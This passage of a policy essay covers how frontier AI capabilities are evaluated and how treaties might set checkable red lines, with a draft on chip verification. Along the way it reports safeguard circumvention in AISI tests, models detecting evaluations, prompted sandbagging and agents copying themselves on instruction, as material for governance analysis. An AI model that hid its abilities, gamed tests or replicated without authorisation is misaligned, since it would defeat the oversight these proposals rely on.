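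**Biology and chemistry.** Besides uplift studies, evaluators use written questions, which are easy to repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI found models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that testers could get around the safeguards of every system it tested. A rule should therefore specify whether testers measure a model with or without its safeguards.

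**Cyber.** Testers typically give the model a computer system to break into. Scoring is simple because the model either reaches the target or doesn't, but the results are harder to interpret, since a model that finds weaknesses for criminals also finds them for the people who fix them. The AISI found rapid improvement in both attack and defence. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was stronger evidence of what models can do to real systems than a score on a copied network.

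**Autonomy.** METR's best-known measure here is the time horizon. People complete a large set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, and a and b come from the model's results. The time horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half. A model that solves 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This does not mean that the model works for four hours, as it may finish in minutes. It also fails half the time on tasks of that length.

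Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

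Results on everyday work are much weaker. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published to estimate the horizon on real tasks at an 80 percent success rate. Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, whereas METR's chart would suggest about 5 and 11 hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A treaty threshold of "a week of autonomous work" would already apply to several models if measured on METR's tasks, and perhaps to none if measured on Epoch AI's.

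AI research evaluations test whether a model could take over the work of improving AI. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with an open-ended research task that ends in a written report, a test of conceptual reasoning, and a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. The next model, Mythos 5.2, did well enough on the competition task that METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

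### Why METR finds capabilities harder to measure

In the title of its latest capability update, published on 20 November 2026, METR states that research-related abilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". For this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks much longer than those in the original set, as well as open-ended tasks that need judgment.

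In one of the new tasks, a model designs an AI evaluation and METR's staff decide whether they could use it. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

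Measuring models' abilities has become harder partly because the models have improved. When they could manage only short tasks, METR could pay several people to do each one and time them. Few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Tasks that need judgment are even harder to evaluate because a computer can't mark them, and METR has only a few. Tasks that are harder to mark are also harder to use in reinforcement learning, so progress on tasks that a computer can mark may be a poor guide to progress on the rest.

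*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation it tested. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times are wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, a horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours might really be as short as 17 or as long as 92. At the current rate of improvement, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. Seismologists who measured Soviet nuclear tests had an error of a factor of two, but what they were measuring stayed the same from year to year.

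Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that set its thresholds at regular multiples of human time could give far more warning at some points than at others.

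### Why a low score may not settle compliance

A high score on a sound test is fairly strong evidence that a model can do the task, though testers should check how it got its answer in case it cheated. A low score shows only that these testers, with the effort they made, did not get the model to do the task.

Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one attempt in 20. A tester who gives it one attempt per network will report a success rate of 5 percent. A tester who allows 50 independent attempts per network will see at least one success 92 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is relevant if an attacker can retry easily without getting caught. Tools, thinking time and prompts can also change a model's score. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a refusal to answer. A company that wants its model to stay under a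 capability threshold has little reason to test this thoroughly.

A test also stops being informative once models can do nearly all of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded from this and other evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Saturation had already made METR's time horizon estimates imprecise. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about thirteen months of progress. With an interval that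 wide, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was above a threshold of 24 hours.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often recognise a test, an ability it calls evaluation awareness, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

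A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have acted anyway, so the 96 percent figure is a reason for caution but doesn't by itself make the results wrong. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These figures come from different tests and a different definition, so they don't correct the AISI's figure. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of which way those choices moved, or how far. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

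The problem is probably worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested only has to behave well for a while, whereas hiding a dangerous ability would require it to underperform deliberately and believably across many tasks. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the AISI found models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. That finding is about a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. An agreement that relies on low scores should require evaluators to check for deliberate underperformance each time.

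### Who tests, and on what terms

| Tester | Access | Control over publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | The developer | It judges its own product |
| An outside evaluator before release | A few days with the model, plus what the developer shares | The evaluator drafts, and the developer may edit | It relies on the developer's account |
| An embedded assessor | Internal tools and documents, within agreed limits | The assessor publishes, and the developer may redact | The developer can end the arrangement |
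| A government institute | Whatever law or agreement provides | The government | Other governments may not trust it |
| An international body | None so far | A treaty would have to decide | It does not yet exist |

Developers have the best access to their models and often the most expertise, but they are also under pressure to launch on schedule. The usual remedy has been a short test by an outside group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR based its assessment primarily on what Anthropic told it and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

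On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They also publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

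METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report under the new terms with Anthropic, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know which findings these are, but they have to rely on METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

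Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about revocation. Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

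Government testers could have that kind of authority. Microsoft, which develops frontier models itself, calls in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and notes that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. This matters most for weapons, where a realistic test may depend on secrets that no government would give a private evaluator. But a government institute's findings are less convincing abroad. If American officials cleared an American model that gave the country a military advantage, China would have no particular reason to believe them, and the United States would have no more reason to believe Chinese officials about a Chinese model.

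An international body would be more credible to both sides, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors. But no worldwide body has the power to test frontier models. Creating one would mean asking each company and government to let foreigners examine its most valuable software.

### What a treaty would need beyond a promise to evaluate

Signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", which would leave the amount of testing almost entirely up to them. Even a firm promise to evaluate every model above a compute threshold would leave four questions open.

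The parties would need common methods. For each dangerous ability, an annex could specify the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, the comparison group and the statistical test. Some of the groundwork exists, since METR now runs its tests on Inspect, open-source software from the AISI. When METR (2026) switched to Inspect and revised its tasks, the estimated time horizons of the 14 models it remeasured changed somewhat, though they generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. An annex would therefore have to specify the version of each test and who may replace it once models score near its maximum.

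They would also need to recognise one another's results, or a company that sells worldwide would face a separate test in every country. Microsoft proposes shared specifications, qualifications for evaluators and joint exercises, with results recognised where requirements and methods are equivalent. The AISI signed an agreement on evaluation practices with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Those governments already trust one another. Rivals could begin by measuring the same thing together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. If one country's testers got a model to find 12 of the 20 planted weaknesses and another's got the same model to find 9, they would learn that their elicitation methods differ before a company's release depended on the result.

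Developers and testers both have secrets to protect. A developer wants to protect its methods, and a rival state would value the information that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Testers have to keep their questions secret because a developer could train its model on them and because some would be dangerous to publish. One workable rule would let a developer redact technical evidence but not hide the score, the comparison with the threshold, or the fact that it had redacted something. METR's terms with Anthropic already come close to this.

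The last gap is the lack of a rule for inconclusive results, which may soon be the usual outcome at the frontier. Counting them as passes would reward developers for running small trials and putting little effort into elicitation, but counting them as failures would fail harmless models. Suppose developers had to show, at the usual level of confidence, that their model did not double novices' success rate. In a trial like Active Site's, a model that gave no help would pass only about one time in five.

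One compromise would be to treat an inconclusive result as a temporary fail. The developer could not release the model, and would have to guard its weights as if the model had crossed the threshold, until a larger or better test settled the question within a fixed period. Developers would then have a reason to pay for good tests. They could also make the tests more informative by choosing tasks that about half of the unaided group can do, since a task that only one novice in 15 completes provides very little information about the participants. The parties would still have to decide whether to lift these restrictions if the period ends and the evaluators remain unsure.

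## Red lines: what can be forbidden in terms that can be checked

An evaluation can show that a model spots 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, but someone still has to decide whether building or releasing such a model should be allowed. Scientists, campaigners and companies have proposed many prohibitions, some of which would be nearly impossible to enforce because they forbid something that no outsider could observe or that nobody has defined.

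### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and practices

| What the line forbids | Example | Who could notice a breach | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use, meaning something people do with AI | A government lets an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | Insiders, sometimes the AI provider or the victims | Usually once the use has begun, and often after harm |
| A behaviour, meaning something a system does | An AI agent copies itself to an outside server without permission | The operator, from its logs, or the server's owner | During or after the event, unless it happens in a test |
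| A capability, meaning something a model could do | A model can guide untrained people through making a virus | Evaluators with access to the model | After training and, with luck, before release |
| A development practice, meaning a way of building AI | An AI system starts training its successor without human approval | Staff, auditors, or the company that rents out the chips | Before the new model exists |

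The same fear can lead to any of these. To protect the water company in the earlier example, governments could forbid people to attack it with AI, or forbid operators to let agents attack it unprompted. They could also forbid models that find more than ten of the planted weaknesses, or forbid developers to train models by rewarding successful break-ins. Criminal law already covers the first ban, which mainly helps after an attack has stopped the pumps. The training ban would take effect earliest, but it would also stop companies from training models to find weaknesses for the people who fix them.

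Only a few companies can break a rule about frontier training, so inspectors would know where to look for a forbidden development practice, though they would still need permission to enter. Rules about uses are harder to check because anyone with an internet connection can break them.

A provider can sometimes catch a forbidden use before it does harm. Anthropic has banned customers from using its services to develop new ways of breaking encryption, according to Digi.no's *Microsoft slår alarm* (2026). Because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, the company can look for such requests and refuse them. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, which users download and run themselves.

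### What the main proposals would forbid

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a list of five red lines in Beijing. The 24 signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should

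- have the power to duplicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
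- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the tests that the other red lines depend on. If a model can hide its abilities, a low score on a weapons test is weak evidence that it lacks them.

Three of the five lines concern what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without causing harm. The words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" are also open to argument. The signatories evidently knew this, because they called for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

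Their enforcement plan was more concrete. Governments would register models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. A country would have access to global markets only if its regulations passed an international audit. IDAIS met again in Venice that September to discuss how to prevent breaches. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes one of the resulting proposals, in which national AI safety authorities would commit to model registration and disclosure as part of international emergency agreements.

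The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments for "clear and verifiable" red lines but does not choose any. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them attract more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed, as an organisation.

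The organisers do offer examples, one of which would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Inspectors could test part of this with a drill, but switching off one copy would not show that copies elsewhere could be switched off. Another would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Whether a model crosses that line depends on how quickly other companies repair their software, so the answer could change within months, and a developer could not find it by testing its own model.

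The Global Call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement that would already be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments had not reached one by early December. The organisers' own plan was less ambitious than their deadline, since its last step for 2026 was a UN resolution or a ministerial statement that would open negotiations. They had held six workshops in five countries and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six subjects came up at every workshop:

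- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

That is useful agreement about what to discuss, but it does not settle where any line should go.

Microsoft's proposal of 8 December 2026 calls for putting recursive self-improvement and AI applications designed to break encryption off limits to private companies. *Microsoft calls for 'legal limits' on dangerous AI tools* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the definition of recursive self-improvement given by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which covers autonomous self-improvement at the frontier "with unlimited amounts of compute" and "without meaningful human primacy or oversight". A law with that wording would apply to no company, because none has unlimited compute.

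The paper that accompanied Smith's post is more tentative. In it, Microsoft calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits, and proposes "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy, capability and risk increase. Legislators would create the powers in advance. Officials could start by demanding information and tests, and later restrict access to computing power if necessary.

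Smith compares this to nuclear power, where governments and national laboratories do most of the advanced research. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also suggested moving some frontier computing to a national laboratory by 2029 or 2030. A rule that stops only private companies is closer to a licensing system than to a red line, and it would do little to reassure a rival state. If the United States barred Anthropic from a line of research and then pursued it in a government laboratory, China would have at least as much reason to worry.

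Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects the company of supporting rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Microsoft has partly answered this by proposing to exempt open-weight models from mandatory government testing. A ban on recursive self-improvement at the frontier would affect few small companies, because few could afford to attempt it, but a ban on code-breaking tools could well affect small security firms.

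### The line on nuclear weapons

China and the United States have already accepted one narrow red line. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their declaration defined no terms and set up no inspections.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the two leaders' statement as support for a broader ban on delegating launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would not stop either country from using AI to interpret radar signals, choose targets or recommend a launch. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president has four minutes to approve it. A human would still make the decision, but almost everything the president knew about the attack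 would have come from the system.

Neither country can check the other's compliance, because nuclear command systems are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. They could agree anyway because neither leader is likely to want a machine to take over that decision. The gain from cheating in the earlier calculation is therefore close to zero, so the agreement can survive even though cheating would probably go undetected. It is a weak precedent for limits on frontier training, which both countries very much want to do.

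### Does copying on instruction count?

A ban on autonomous replication is less clear than it sounds when someone tries to test for it. In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told AI agents built on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba to replicate themselves. The agents produced working copies in 50 percent of trials with Meta's model and 90 percent with Alibaba's. The researchers said that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication.

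Whether the agents crossed the red line depends on what it forbids. The experiment showed that they could copy themselves, so they would cross a line that forbids having that ability, but not one that forbids copying without permission, because the researchers had asked for the copies. The wording of the Beijing statement does not clearly separate the two, since it requires human "approval *and* assistance", and the agents had approval but did the copying themselves.

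A red line at the ability to self-copy would now be far too broad, because a model's weights are stored in files and any competent coding agent can copy files. Usually, an agent can't copy itself because the operator's security keeps it from accessing its own weights. It therefore makes more sense to forbid unauthorised copying.

A vague version would read: "No AI system shall replicate autonomously." A checkable version might read:

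> This article covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP whose weights are not public. An operator must not let an AI system start a copy of such a model on any computer that is not on the operator's registered list. Only a named employee of the organisation that controls the weights may add a computer to the list, in writing and beforehand. Tests are exempt if they run on a network with no outside connection and the operator has notified the inspectors. If a model copies itself in a test without being instructed to, the operator must report it within 24 hours and delay release until the inspectors have reviewed the case.

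The two versions treat ordinary cases very differently:

| Event | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| A tester tells a model to copy itself in a notified, sealed network | Unclear | Allowed |
| A model does the same without instructions | Probably a breach | Report and delayed release |
| An agent starts 20 copies of itself on its provider's listed servers to divide up a job | A breach, read literally | Allowed |
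| A criminal tells a company's agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does | Arguably allowed, because a human asked | A breach by the company |
| An agent that runs on an open-weight model downloads another copy | A breach, read literally | Not covered |

The last row is a real gap, but no rule about copying can do much once the weights are public.

Inspectors could compare the registered list with records of data leaving the operator's network. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes, so a quick transfer would be conspicuous. But an agent could send two terabytes over 30 days at less than a megabyte a second, which a large data centre might easily overlook. A breach could therefore go undetected, even though the rule makes it recognisable.

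### Where would 26 percent fall?

Microsoft and IDAIS both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. It would be hard to say when this has happened. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions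 while people supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

Digi.no reported the 26 percent figure as the share of Anthropic's development of new models that used recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves that term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." If a news site can read the figure this way in good faith, a suspicious government could too.

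A treaty could put the line in several places:

| Line | Anthropic in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI-led research | Over, at 26 percent |
| No more than half of research AI-led | Under |
| No fully autonomous research | Under, at zero |
| No new model without human approval | The 26 percent figure can't settle it |

A limit of 50 percent might not last long. If Claude's share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50 percent around February 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it would have reached 50 percent in October 2026. Two data points are too few to show which path is right.

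The percentage would also be easy to manipulate. A company near the limit could add a human sign-off to some tasks, or divide the remaining human work into more categories. The measure also relies on one Anthropic model to judge what another has done. This is reasonable for a voluntary disclosure, but a rival state would hardly accept it as proof of compliance.

"Meaningful oversight" is no easier to define. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. Anthropic could correctly say that it monitors its agents on an enormous scale, and a critic could correctly say that people review only one flagged transcript in 2,000, although the figures exclude employees' supervision of their own agents.

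It would be better to draw the line at decisions that leave a record. A vague version would read: "No AI system shall improve itself without meaningful human oversight." A checkable version might read:

> A developer must not start a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP until two named employees have approved its purpose, method and compute budget in writing. No AI system may hold the credentials needed to start such a run. Smaller training experiments that AI systems start without human approval may together use no more than 1 percent of the developer's compute in any month. The developer must log all training runs. Auditors may compare the log with records from the chips and interview the employees who gave approval.

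The numbers are placeholders. The limit on smaller experiments matters because an AI system could discover a better training method without a large run.

This version also has a weakness, because a tired employee might approve whatever Claude recommends. Auditors could pick ten approved runs and ask the employees what alternatives they considered, which would expose the worst cases. But a signature proves only that someone had the chance to stop the run, not that they understood it.

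Nobody could tell from the 26 percent figure whether Anthropic would comply with this rule. The figure would be more useful as a warning sign. For example, a developer whose models led a quarter of its research might have to let in outside assessors.

### Objections

Red lines are easier to agree on before anyone has crossed them, because afterwards some company will have a product to defend. Waiting can also be risky when the share of AI-led research at a leading company can rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Still, it may be too early to draw red lines, since nobody knows which abilities will turn out to be the most dangerous. The Beijing statement supports this objection, because its wording on replication would already prohibit ordinary coding agents. The objection is strongest against lines based on capabilities, which evaluators still struggle to measure. It is weaker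 against requiring a person to approve every large training run, which makes sense whatever the resulting model can do.

Some lines are harder to verify than others. No inspector could measure whether an AI system had "unduly" increased its influence. IDAIS would require developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross a line, for instance through tests or mathematical proofs. But nobody can yet prove this about a frontier model, and tests are often inconclusive. The requirement would stop frontier development altogether if regulators applied it strictly, and would let through anyone with a persuasive report if they didn't. The checkable versions above avoid part of the problem by relying on lists, signatures and logs, which work for a company that lets auditors in but would not expose a secret government laboratory.

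Companies may also treat a red line as permission to do everything short of it, just as a speed limit of 55 lets drivers continue at 50. Microsoft's graduated measures would help, because a developer would face more scrutiny as it got closer to the line. Developers would still be tempted to approach it, but other parties would have some warning, and without the line developers could go even further.

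Encryption is the clearest example of the risk to useful research. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. If private researchers could not use AI to attack ciphers, they might miss weaknesses that criminals or foreign governments then found. Governments could still do this work under Smith's proposal, but their intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep the weaknesses they find secret.

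The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and protection against attack. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by permitting some otherwise forbidden work in declared laboratories, with a limit on its scale and regular inspections. Without those conditions, states could easily abuse such an exemption, as Russian officials did when they called the Soviet biological weapons programme defensive.

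### Who rejects international limits

The American government has objected to international control of AI. In September 2025, the week the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was launched, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The government has also resisted limits that a company placed on its use of AI. According to the *Global Call*, the Department of War had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, which refused in early 2026 to lift its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

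But the same government does restrain AI companies at home. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, reports that Smith praised the Trump administration for informally insisting that laboratories delay releases or do more testing. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, but countries could still pass matching national laws without one. The nuclear statement didn't create an international body either. But under matching national laws, each government would judge its own compliance, as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

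Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its head of global affairs wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". OpenAI's position is milder. Giella describes the company as more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block models, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". He added that interpreting such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". An international agreement based on such limits would need a judge whom rival governments accept, and Kratsios's statement makes it hard to see who that could be.

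## Draft agreements that combine all three, and how compliance would be checked

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the risks are under control, which could take decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think developers are not on track to make it safe. The United States and China would administer the treaty together, each with a veto, because rival governments might accept rulings they make themselves.

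### A treaty that stops the frontier

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods keep increasing how capable a model the same amount of compute can produce. The upper compute threshold is also the red line, so a company that exceeds it would break the treaty even if its model turned out to be harmless.

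A company that wants to train in the middle band must open its code and data to inspectors and estimate how much compute the run will use. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the company may use only training methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test finished models, mainly to see whether the thresholds need to change, and may exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

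To keep rising efficiency from undermining these limits, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Officials would check compliance mostly by keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000, whom officials could interview. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

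If a state breaks the rules, the American and Chinese members of the governing council can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging computers and bombing data centres. A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

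The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate that research, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development, so governments that adopted the 2025 text now would probably need those extra controls from the start.

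### Designs that pause only on a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which auditors would examine the models, security and management of developers who train above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop development, so large harmless models would remain legal.

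The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a similar rule for automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold for risky automation, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

Conditional treaties depend more on evaluations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a conditional treaty would allow the model, whereas the MIRI draft would have stopped the training run because of its size. However, the MIRI draft also gives up the benefits of every larger model, including the safe ones.

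Whether states would want either kind of treaty is partly a question of game theory. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That depends on how likely a race is to cause disaster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state and racing ahead alone is worth 10, but any race may cause a disaster worth −100 to each state. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, racing alone is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so a state does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. If the chance is 2 percent, racing alone is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the state races.

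Even at 10 percent, a state that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, because it would face the disaster either way and would also fall behind if it held back. Agreement therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously and to be able to see what the other is doing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

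### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start with hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a small number of companies have enough computing power. The MIRI draft would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Count new chips at the factory.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine they require. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from production to its data centre. China's growing chip industry would need inspectors too.
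2. **Find the chips already sold.** Officials would compare owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images.
3. **Register the data centres.** States would list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.
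4. **Inspect.** Inspectors and cameras would stay at registered sites. If evidence pointed to an undeclared site, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the council.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. The times below assume that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

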